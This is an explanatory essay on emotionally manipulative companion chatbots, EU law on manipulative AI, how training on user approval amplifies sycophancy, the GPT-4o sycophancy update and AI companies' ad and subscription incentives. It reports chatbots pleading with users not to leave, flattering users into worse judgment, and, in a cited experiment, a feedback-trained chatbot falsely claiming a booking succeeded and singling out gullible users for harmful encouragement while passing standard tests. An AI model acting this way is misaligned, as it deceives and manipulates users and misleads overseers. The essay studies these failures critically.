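Under this definition, a system can intend an effect without having a mind, as long as its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective. One sign of intent is that the system adapts. If users stopped responding to pleas and the chatbot switched to cliffhangers that kept them just as long, that would be evidence of intent in this sense. A chatbot that was only imitating novels would probably go on pleading. Without the intent requirement, the definition of manipulation would also include a system that did something manipulative once, by chance, while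 trying out different replies.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. It is hard to believe that the woman's companion coerced her, since she could close the app whenever she liked.

Harm is difficult to establish because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A user who spends ten minutes with a chatbot instead of phoning her sister has lost something, but whether she has lost anything is less clear if she would have watched television. They conclude that no agreed definition or reliable test exists yet, and that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

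Responsibility doesn't have to depend on what the software intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent in the designer, the product or the user, or else asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Noggle's encyclopedia article includes a similar proposal, that an algorithm manipulates people if its designer took too little care to prevent this. Even if PolyBuzz's developers never expected their characters to plead with people, they can foresee more manipulative replies once they have read that 59% of goodbyes got one.

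I think that is enough to hold the company responsible, but it doesn't show that the plea was manipulative.

A negligent company is answerable for what its chatbot does to people, just as a shopkeeper who ignores a loose floor tile is to blame when a customer falls, even though he didn't push anyone. To call the chatbot's influence manipulation, one must also show that its replies work by deceiving users or playing on their weaknesses.

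### Friends who say "don't go", and users who ask for it

A companion app's plea to stay differs from a friend's, which few people would want to outlaw. A friend who says "don't go" usually means it, so the guest learns that her company is welcome. The friend also gives up sleep to keep talking, and stops asking when the guest says she has a train to catch. The app gives up nothing when a user stays, and its maker may earn money from the delay.

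Comparing the apps to friends doesn't excuse them, because friends can be manipulative too. If a man told his friend at every goodbye that he existed only for her, her other friends would worry. One participant who had met Jessie wrote on Reddit, "It reminded me of some former 'friends'". The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship. This would explain why the same words can be charming from a new boyfriend but unpleasant from a product.

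A chatbot's emotional pressure is harder to object to when the user wanted a clingy character. People enjoy having their emotions played on in films and novels, and Carroll and colleagues accept that someone can meaningfully consent to influence. A man who sets up a jealous vampire character has no grounds for complaint when it acts jealous, for example by grabbing his arm.

This may also affect the study's figures. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive by design. A real user would have chosen such a character knowingly, so the percentages for these apps may overstate how often people meet a plea they didn't ask for. That explanation is less convincing for Replika, where the researchers created a new profile for every conversation and still found manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes.

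Consent to a story also has limits. The man agreed to a vampire who doesn't want him to leave, but he probably didn't agree to an app that makes it harder for him to go to bed. A company could respect both wishes by letting the character sulk within the story and having it break character when the user says he really has to stop. Users can also end a chat without answering the character's plea to stay.

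### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers much less than the everyday meaning of "manipulation", because all of these conditions must hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
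- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The farewell tactics seem to fit the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" better than its language about subliminal manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the subliminal language applies, but users read these messages on a screen. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses a draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that "purposefully" should require a systematic pattern rather than an accident, without requiring a system to plan as people do. An app that answers more than half of all goodbyes with a hook or a plea seems to show such a pattern, though a court might want evidence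 about how the company built it.

The company couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that the plea was visible, because the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. The Act can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

The experiments give some support to the conditions about behaviour, since people who received a plea stayed longer on average than those who didn't. But 26 extra seconds probably don't amount to a material distortion. A false claim that the companion needs the user could impair an informed decision, though most of the participants who wrote back still knew they wanted to leave and said so.

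The requirement of significant harm is the hardest to meet. One guilt-inducing farewell would almost certainly not meet it. The recitals allow for harm that builds up over time, so a stronger case would involve a user whose companion chatbot talked her out of logging off night after night until she lost her job or became ill. Her lawyers would have to show that the chatbot's pleas contributed to this harm and that she wouldn't have stayed up anyway.

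A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban could protect a fourteen-year-old, but it doesn't list loneliness, and it also requires significant harm. For ordinary cases where a chatbot pressures a user to stay after they say goodbye, the EU's older consumer law may be more useful. It prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring proof of significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the practice was likely to affect a consumer's decision about the service.

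## How training on user approval can produce flattery

A chatbot can flatter people even if its developers don't want it to. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them even though this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. One likely source is a common training method that teaches the model to give replies people approve of. If people like flattery even slightly more than they should, this method can turn that preference into a strong habit in the model.

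### From comparing replies to tuning a chatbot

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The reward model can score any reply, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

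Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding over an old debt. Reply A tells him he stood up for himself. Reply B asks how his brother might have felt. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. If raters choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, the gap between the scores must be:

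r_A − r_B = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

In the last step, the developer rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalises it for drifting too far from its original replies, because the reward model is only reliable for text like the text it learned from. A number called β sets the strength of that penalty. If the training works perfectly, the chatbot ends up with this distribution of replies:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

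The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the flattering one by:

exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58

The man now gets the flattering reply 58 times out of 59, or about 98% of the time. The raters preferred it only 60% of the time, but tuning pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. The two percentages would match only if β were 1. The table applies the formula to other cases, again with two replies that start out equally likely.

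| Raters who prefer flattery | Flattery after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Tuning amplifies a preference for honesty just as strongly, so if only 40% of raters prefer flattery, it almost disappears.

In real training, replies also differ in length, accuracy and tone, the reward model makes mistakes, and tuning never quite reaches the ideal distribution. Rafailov's method doesn't use a separate reward model, but it targets the same distribution, so it wouldn't remove the problem by itself.

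### When tuning makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that gentle tuning makes a chatbot endorse users' false beliefs more often if endorsing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger tuning, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can have the same effect even if flattery scores worse on average. The result also depends on how often the original model flatters. If it does so only once in 10,000 replies, the tuning in the wedding example still leaves flattery below 1%.

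They then checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had the models score them. The replies that agreed had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

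When the researchers had the chatbot write more candidate replies and used the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. So approval-based training can correct one misconception and reinforce another, depending on which reply the reward model scores higher.

### Approval also tracks real help

People often approve of a reply because it helped them, as when a recipe works or a diagnosis of a broken boiler proves correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that raters tended to favour truthful replies in a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. With other qualities held equal, they also tended to favour replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices.

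Agreement is sometimes the right answer, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, analysed three large collections of human comparisons between pairs of replies. In many comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The paper's figures imply that when one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third.

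That 59% is close to the 60% in the wedding example, but much of it came from cases where the user was right. Users' claims about moral or personal matters that the researchers judged wrong are a better test of flattery. On these, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's collection, which came from paid workers. In Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries, the more agreeable reply lost slightly more often than it won.

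Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages, because they hold the misconceptions those messages contain. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the three collections also differ in other ways. If Shapira and colleagues are right, a thumbs-up from the man who skipped the wedding is weaker evidence that the advice was good than a stranger's rating would be.

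User approval therefore seems to have some value as a guide, but not to be a safe one. Users are good at judging whether a spreadsheet formula works, but much worse at judging whether they treated a brother fairly. A reward model trained on all their ratings may learn to reward agreement in general.

### Ratings that come too early

A user usually rates a reply within seconds, but its effects may take weeks to appear. The man might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up tonight and discover at Christmas that his brother no longer wants him in the house. He never learns how things would have gone if he had read the other reply. He is also unlikely to go back and change the rating, so the flattering reply stays in the company's training data as a success.

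Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average approval to potentially disempowering conversations, including those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users seemed to regret a message they had sent or a value judgment they had made. Users can mark down advice they regret by the time they rate it, but someone who has come to believe a false story about his colleagues may be grateful for it. The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show which reply pleased or annoyed the user.

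The same researchers tested whether a reward model would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as deciding a moral question for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best. Choosing among more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. This is a better result than expected from the thumbs-up data, but a reward model that neither favours nor penalises such replies won't fix the problem. The prompts were also artificial, and the model that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

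People's preference for a warm chatbot can also weaken over time. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage of warm models over cool ones shrank over the month, so a company that compared them after a single chat would have overestimated how much people would prefer the warm ones later.

### Advice that people like and that makes them less willing to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence that people approve of flattering advice even as it affects their judgment. The researchers first gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved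 badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o and some of the other models tested, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such advice. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

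After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others, or roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

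Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If a company trained a chatbot on these ratings, it would reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

Flattering replies in a neutral, machine-like style affected people's judgment about as much as warm ones. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more, but it didn't influence their view of the conflict any more strongly. A company could therefore make its assistant's tone less warm without reducing the effect of its flattery on users' judgment.

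The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as support. The results compare approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the advice, not whether they later acted on them.

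### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery reaching the public is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

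OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply scores 0.24 higher overall. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either reply before tuning then flatters about 8% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight and users' preferences stay the same, the flattering reply scores 0.15 higher, and the model flatters about 82% of the time.

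But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and to how the model used fresher data might also have contributed. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. Asking users whether they liked the new model was a poor check, because the fault was that it pleased them too much. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

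### Training for longer conversations

Companies can also train on engagement directly, without ratings. Chai, one of the companion apps in the farewell study, did this early on. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained to predict, among other things, whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot itself stayed unchanged. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

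In tests on Chai's own users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. The best version also raised the share of new users still active after 30 days by about 30%. The paper has an "X" in several places where a number should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

A reward model of this kind doesn't measure why someone sends another message. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, many people answered a clingy plea just to say, politely or angrily, that they were leaving. Under Chai's simplest label, such a reply would count as evidence that the plea was engaging. This doesn't mean that Chai's system learned to plead. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them.

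Irvine and colleagues also found that a reward model predicting whether the conversation would continue made chats 24% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12%. Another, which predicted whether users would leave a reply alone instead of asking for a new version, made chats only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Avoiding replies that people disliked apparently did more to bring them back than keeping them talking. This somewhat supports the view that user feedback tracks quality, though people may also return to things that are bad for them.

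### Learning which users to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a company trained a chatbot only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly retrained a small model, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

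In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage people from taking the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. In another setting, users talked about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

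The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or overly dependent on it. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to single them out when the researchers removed the explicit statements that they were gullible. An average across all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy also often missed it.

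Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how any company's chatbot behaves. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad advice, and commercial developers combine ratings with other signals. But users who already relied too heavily on the chatbot were most at risk in the experiment, and such users are also the ones who could be harmed most in real life.

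### Warmer models, and what developers have changed

Training on approval could explain the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured across models released from 2023 to 2025, since people at first find moderately warm models more engaging. But companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose, and the trend alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, block launches over behaviour problems even if trial users liked the model, and give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes address the failure of April 2025, but a general test could still miss a model that flatters only a few susceptible users, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

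Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the wedding example, a penalty of 0.41 on the flattering reply would exactly cancel its advantage and leave the chatbot no more flattering than before tuning. They prove that the right penalty stops tuning from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. Endorsement is hard to detect reliably, however, because a reply can support someone's mistake just by leaving out the facts against it.

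Developers also rely less on human raters than they used to. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples based on a company's written principles, although human feedback is still central. AI judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, and used them to train a small model. Even with these values, the effect was modest. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised them than when the instructions played them down.

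A larger effect appeared after training. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when a profile of the user appeared directly before the user's message. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Someone who wants a frank opinion may therefore do better to ask in a new chat with memory switched off.

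## How companies earn money from continued use

Flattery and warmth may keep people chatting, but whether the company profits from the extra time depends mostly on where its money comes from. Every reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for, and under some pricing models, an extra hour of chatting brings in no revenue.

### What one more hour is worth

With a flat subscription, the company receives the same amount however much the subscriber chats. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans cost $20 and $200 a month, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). A Plus subscriber who chats for forty hours costs OpenAI more than one who chats for two, so the extra hours help the company only if they make the subscriber more likely to renew.

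In the BG2Pod podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026), Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, says the company introduced subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use ChatGPT. Chips are still scarce, so the cost of an hour of use includes the value of whatever else OpenAI could have done with them. Turley compares an unlimited plan to unlimited electricity, which nobody sells, and expects pricing to change.

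A company that charges for extras such as additional messages, voice calls or images earns the price of each one minus the cost of producing it, so heavy use directly increases its profit. The buyer at least sees a price each time.

Advertising lets a company earn money from people who pay nothing. The more they chat, the more ads it can show them, though someone comparing washing machines is worth far more to an advertiser than someone describing a dream.

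Conversations are also useful as data for improving the model and choosing ads. Turley describes automatic classifiers that OpenAI uses to learn what people do with ChatGPT, and credits the most active users with discovering uses the company hadn't thought of. If so, OpenAI probably learns more from someone's first attempt at a new task than from their hundredth hour on a familiar one. Using this data can also bring legal costs. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside firms review conversations without users' consent.

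A simple model puts most of this together:

profit per user = r(h)·V + (a − c)·h

Here h is the number of hours a person uses the product in a month, and r(h) is the chance that they renew given those hours. V is the value of a subscriber who renews, a is advertising income per hour, and c is computing cost per hour. The term a could also include income from extras or data.

Take some invented numbers. There are no ads, an hour costs $0.15, and one more hour raises the chance of renewal by half a percentage point. If a kept subscriber is worth $20, the hour loses money:

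0.005 × $20 − $0.15 = −$0.05

If a kept subscriber is worth $200, it pays:

0.005 × $200 − $0.15 = $0.85

A company that looks only one month ahead might value a $20 subscriber at $20. One that expects ten more months of payments would value the same subscriber at about $200, and would have much more reason to encourage use. The break-even value is $30.

Each extra hour presumably adds less to the chance of renewal, since someone who already chats for two hours a day is hardly more likely to renew after a third. Even with V at $200, an extra hour loses the company money if it raises the chance of renewal by less than 0.075 percentage points. So a company that relies on flat subscriptions wants people to use its product regularly, but past some point it would prefer that they use it less.

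Advertising removes that limit once the ads shown in an hour earn more than the computing for that hour costs. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* reports a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that OpenAI's advertising income per query will rise from $0.002 in 2026 to $0.041 in 2030. At an invented rate of 20 queries an hour, that is $0.04 an hour in 2026 and $0.82 in 2030. The table shows the company's gain or loss from one more hour of use, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

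| Advertising income per hour | No effect on renewal | Renewal up 0.5 points, V = $20 | Renewal up 0.5 points, V = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.15 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 |
| $0.04 (2026 forecast) | −$0.11 | −$0.01 | +$0.89 |
| $0.82 (2030 forecast) | +$0.67 | +$0.77 | +$1.67 |

The first column of results also applies to a free user who will never subscribe. On these numbers, ad revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of serving that user for an extra hour, but by 2030 it would.

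In the same forecast, yearly income per user rises from $3.50 in 2026 to $60 in 2030. Dividing by the income per query gives about 1,750 queries per user in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030, which is roughly level given the rounding. So eMarketer expects income per user to grow because each query earns more, not because people chat more. An advertising business can therefore grow without taking up more of people's time. But if each query earns twenty times as much, the company also gains twenty times as much by getting someone to send one more.

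### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see ads on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan at $8 a month. Plus, Pro and the business and education plans have no ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

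The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers with a "sponsored" label, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the chats. Users can turn off personalisation. Free users can also turn off ads entirely if they accept fewer free messages a day, a limit that mainly affects those who use ChatGPT most.

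OpenAI does not allow ads in conversations about mental health, so an hour spent talking about grief should earn it no advertising income. But the rule covers only where ads may appear, and leaves open whether OpenAI can use a conversation about a divorce to choose the ad shown under a recipe the next day.

OpenAI's advertising business started small. In late March, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, about 85% of users were eligible for ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Advertisers paid about $60 per thousand views at launch. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's income over a year, so OpenAI had not necessarily earned $1 billion from ads by then. With more than a billion weekly users, the figure came to about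 a dollar per user per year.

ChatGPT's ad business has kept growing since then. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted more than 100,000 advertisers and 83 countries in the autumn. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized ad revenue at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure is a poor basis for a yearly estimate because it follows a big shopping day. The lower one would be about 4% of the company's total annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, a figure Forlini (2026) takes from a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates that total.

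By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or for results such as a purchase. This rewards OpenAI for reaching people when they are about to buy something. An evening spent confiding in ChatGPT may never lead to a purchase, but long conversations can help OpenAI recognise when someone is ready to buy. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants from several turns of a chat before advertisers' bids compete.

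### The promise about time spent

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and ranks user trust and experience above revenue. A commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, called this the hardest of the company's advertising promises to keep. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned two days after the ads began. According to PPC Land, Hitzig warned in the New York Times that a planned stock market listing could give the company strong reasons to override its privacy commitments.

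Usage figures from the following months seem to support OpenAI. The app analytics firm Apptopia estimated that the average daily user spent 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT on 2 March and 20.6 on 11 May, a fall of 18%. Among the most engaged tenth of users, time fell by 14.5%. Digiday, which published the estimates, found no direct link between the fall and the ads.

But falling minutes don't show what OpenAI was trying to do. It may have tried to raise them and failed, or people may have moved to rivals. Faster and better answers would also shorten visits. If many people joined who ask one quick question a day, the average would fall even if existing users didn't change their habits. The fall among the top tenth of users doesn't rule this out, because as the total number of users grows, the top tenth expands to include lighter users.

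Other figures suggest that use is growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. Sensor Tower (2026), another app-tracking firm, projected that total time spent on generative AI apps worldwide would more than double in 2026. Both are consistent with Apptopia's estimates if more people are making more frequent but shorter visits.

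OpenAI's release decisions would provide better evidence. Companies usually test a change on some users and compare the results with everyone else's. Suppose a new closing question made chats 10% longer but left people no more satisfied. OpenAI's statement would be more credible if the company regularly rejected such changes and kept others that shortened chats because people finished their tasks sooner. Approving a release because it increased time spent chatting would count against the statement, as would staff bonuses tied to that time or a reward model trained to prolong conversations, like the one Chai used. An outside auditor with access to these records could judge this far better than anyone can from app estimates.

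OpenAI's promise also covers only time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Asked to divide 100 points among the things OpenAI measures, Turley gave all of them to long-term retention, meaning whether people are still using ChatGPT months later. In the formula, increasing retention raises r but not necessarily h. Since excessive dependence doesn't require long hours, a company could keep a promise about time and still encourage dependence.

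### Internal targets and lawsuits

Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025 because of intense competition, and aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The executives were also reportedly concerned that a safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with people. A target for daily users doesn't break a promise about minutes of use, but it is an engagement target, and OpenAI could meet it by making ChatGPT more useful or harder to stop using.

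It is also unclear whether OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's break reminders for commercial reasons. After the trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that the idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025. Worry about losing usage time could explain the delay, but according to three employees, some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. That criticism was reasonable, since participants had chosen for themselves how long to chat.

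On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of harming users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their allegations echo earlier claims against Meta over teenagers and social media. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. No court has yet upheld these allegations. If the cases go forward, the states can demand internal documents, including records of product tests that would show what OpenAI was aiming for.

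A week before the eight states sued, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but not about the heaviest users. If the share were 1%, a school with 1,000 users would have ten such pupils.

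### Meta, Google and Anthropic

In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use people's chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks about hiking trails may later see ads for boots, so Meta can profit from a conversation without placing an ad in it. Meta exempted topics such as health, religion and politics, and at first left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

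Google shows ads in its AI search features. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 it extended the ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to 11 more countries. Goldman reports that in January 2026 Google had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app. Google earns about $265 billion a year from advertising elsewhere, so it can afford to wait, but having no current plans doesn't rule out adding ads to Gemini later.

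In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads on every plan and advertised the decision during the Super Bowl. Altman called the commercials dishonest and argued that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. This is a fair point in favour of ads, since a student with no money may be better off with a good assistant that shows ads than with no assistant.

By refusing ads, Anthropic gives up the ad income that each extra hour of use would bring, along with any reason to target ads based on people's chats. But it still gains when a subscriber renews, so it has the same reason as any other subscription company to make Claude hard to give up.

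### Why personal agents are harder to leave

Moving from one ordinary chatbot to another takes a few minutes. Personal agents are harder to replace because much of their usefulness builds up over time. For example, a caterer might let an agent handle her email, calendar and payments for two years. By then, it orders flour every second Thursday and has learned from her corrections which clients pay late and how she likes to turn down a booking. If she moves to a rival agent, she has to grant all the permissions again, rebuild the regular tasks and repeat the corrections. She may also hesitate to trust a new agent with her bank card.

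Suppose a rival service would save a user $5 a month, but switching would take six hours of her time, which she values at $20 an hour. She would need two years of savings to make up for the $120 worth of time. Her current provider could therefore charge a few dollars a month more than the rival, or let its service get slightly worse, without losing her.

In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), the economist Paul Klemperer analysed markets where customers find it difficult or expensive to switch companies. Companies in these markets may compete hard for new customers with low prices, then charge more once those customers are tied in. A free or very cheap agent could be the first stage of that pattern, though it could just be a good offer.

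Turley thinks personalisation is one of the main things that has changed how people return to ChatGPT, because it accumulates information about them and they become familiar with it. In Turley's account, the next step is an assistant that acts unprompted, for example by calling a cab when the user's plane lands. Such an agent may keep its subscriber with hardly any chatting, so r in the formula could stay high even when h is close to zero.

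Some parts of switching to a new agent are easier than they look. The caterer's emails and appointments stay with her email provider, where a new agent can read them. She can also ask the old agent to list her preferences and regular tasks, then give the list to the new one. Companies could make switching easier by letting users export an agent's memory in a form that rivals can use, although the company with the most users has the least reason to offer this.

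### When people return because the product is good

OpenAI argues in its defence that people come back to things that help them. Turley argues that if enough people return after three months, the product must be solving their problems, and that revenue follows. Some people who stop using ChatGPT return months later, apparently because they have found new uses for it. Habit is a less likely explanation after a long break.

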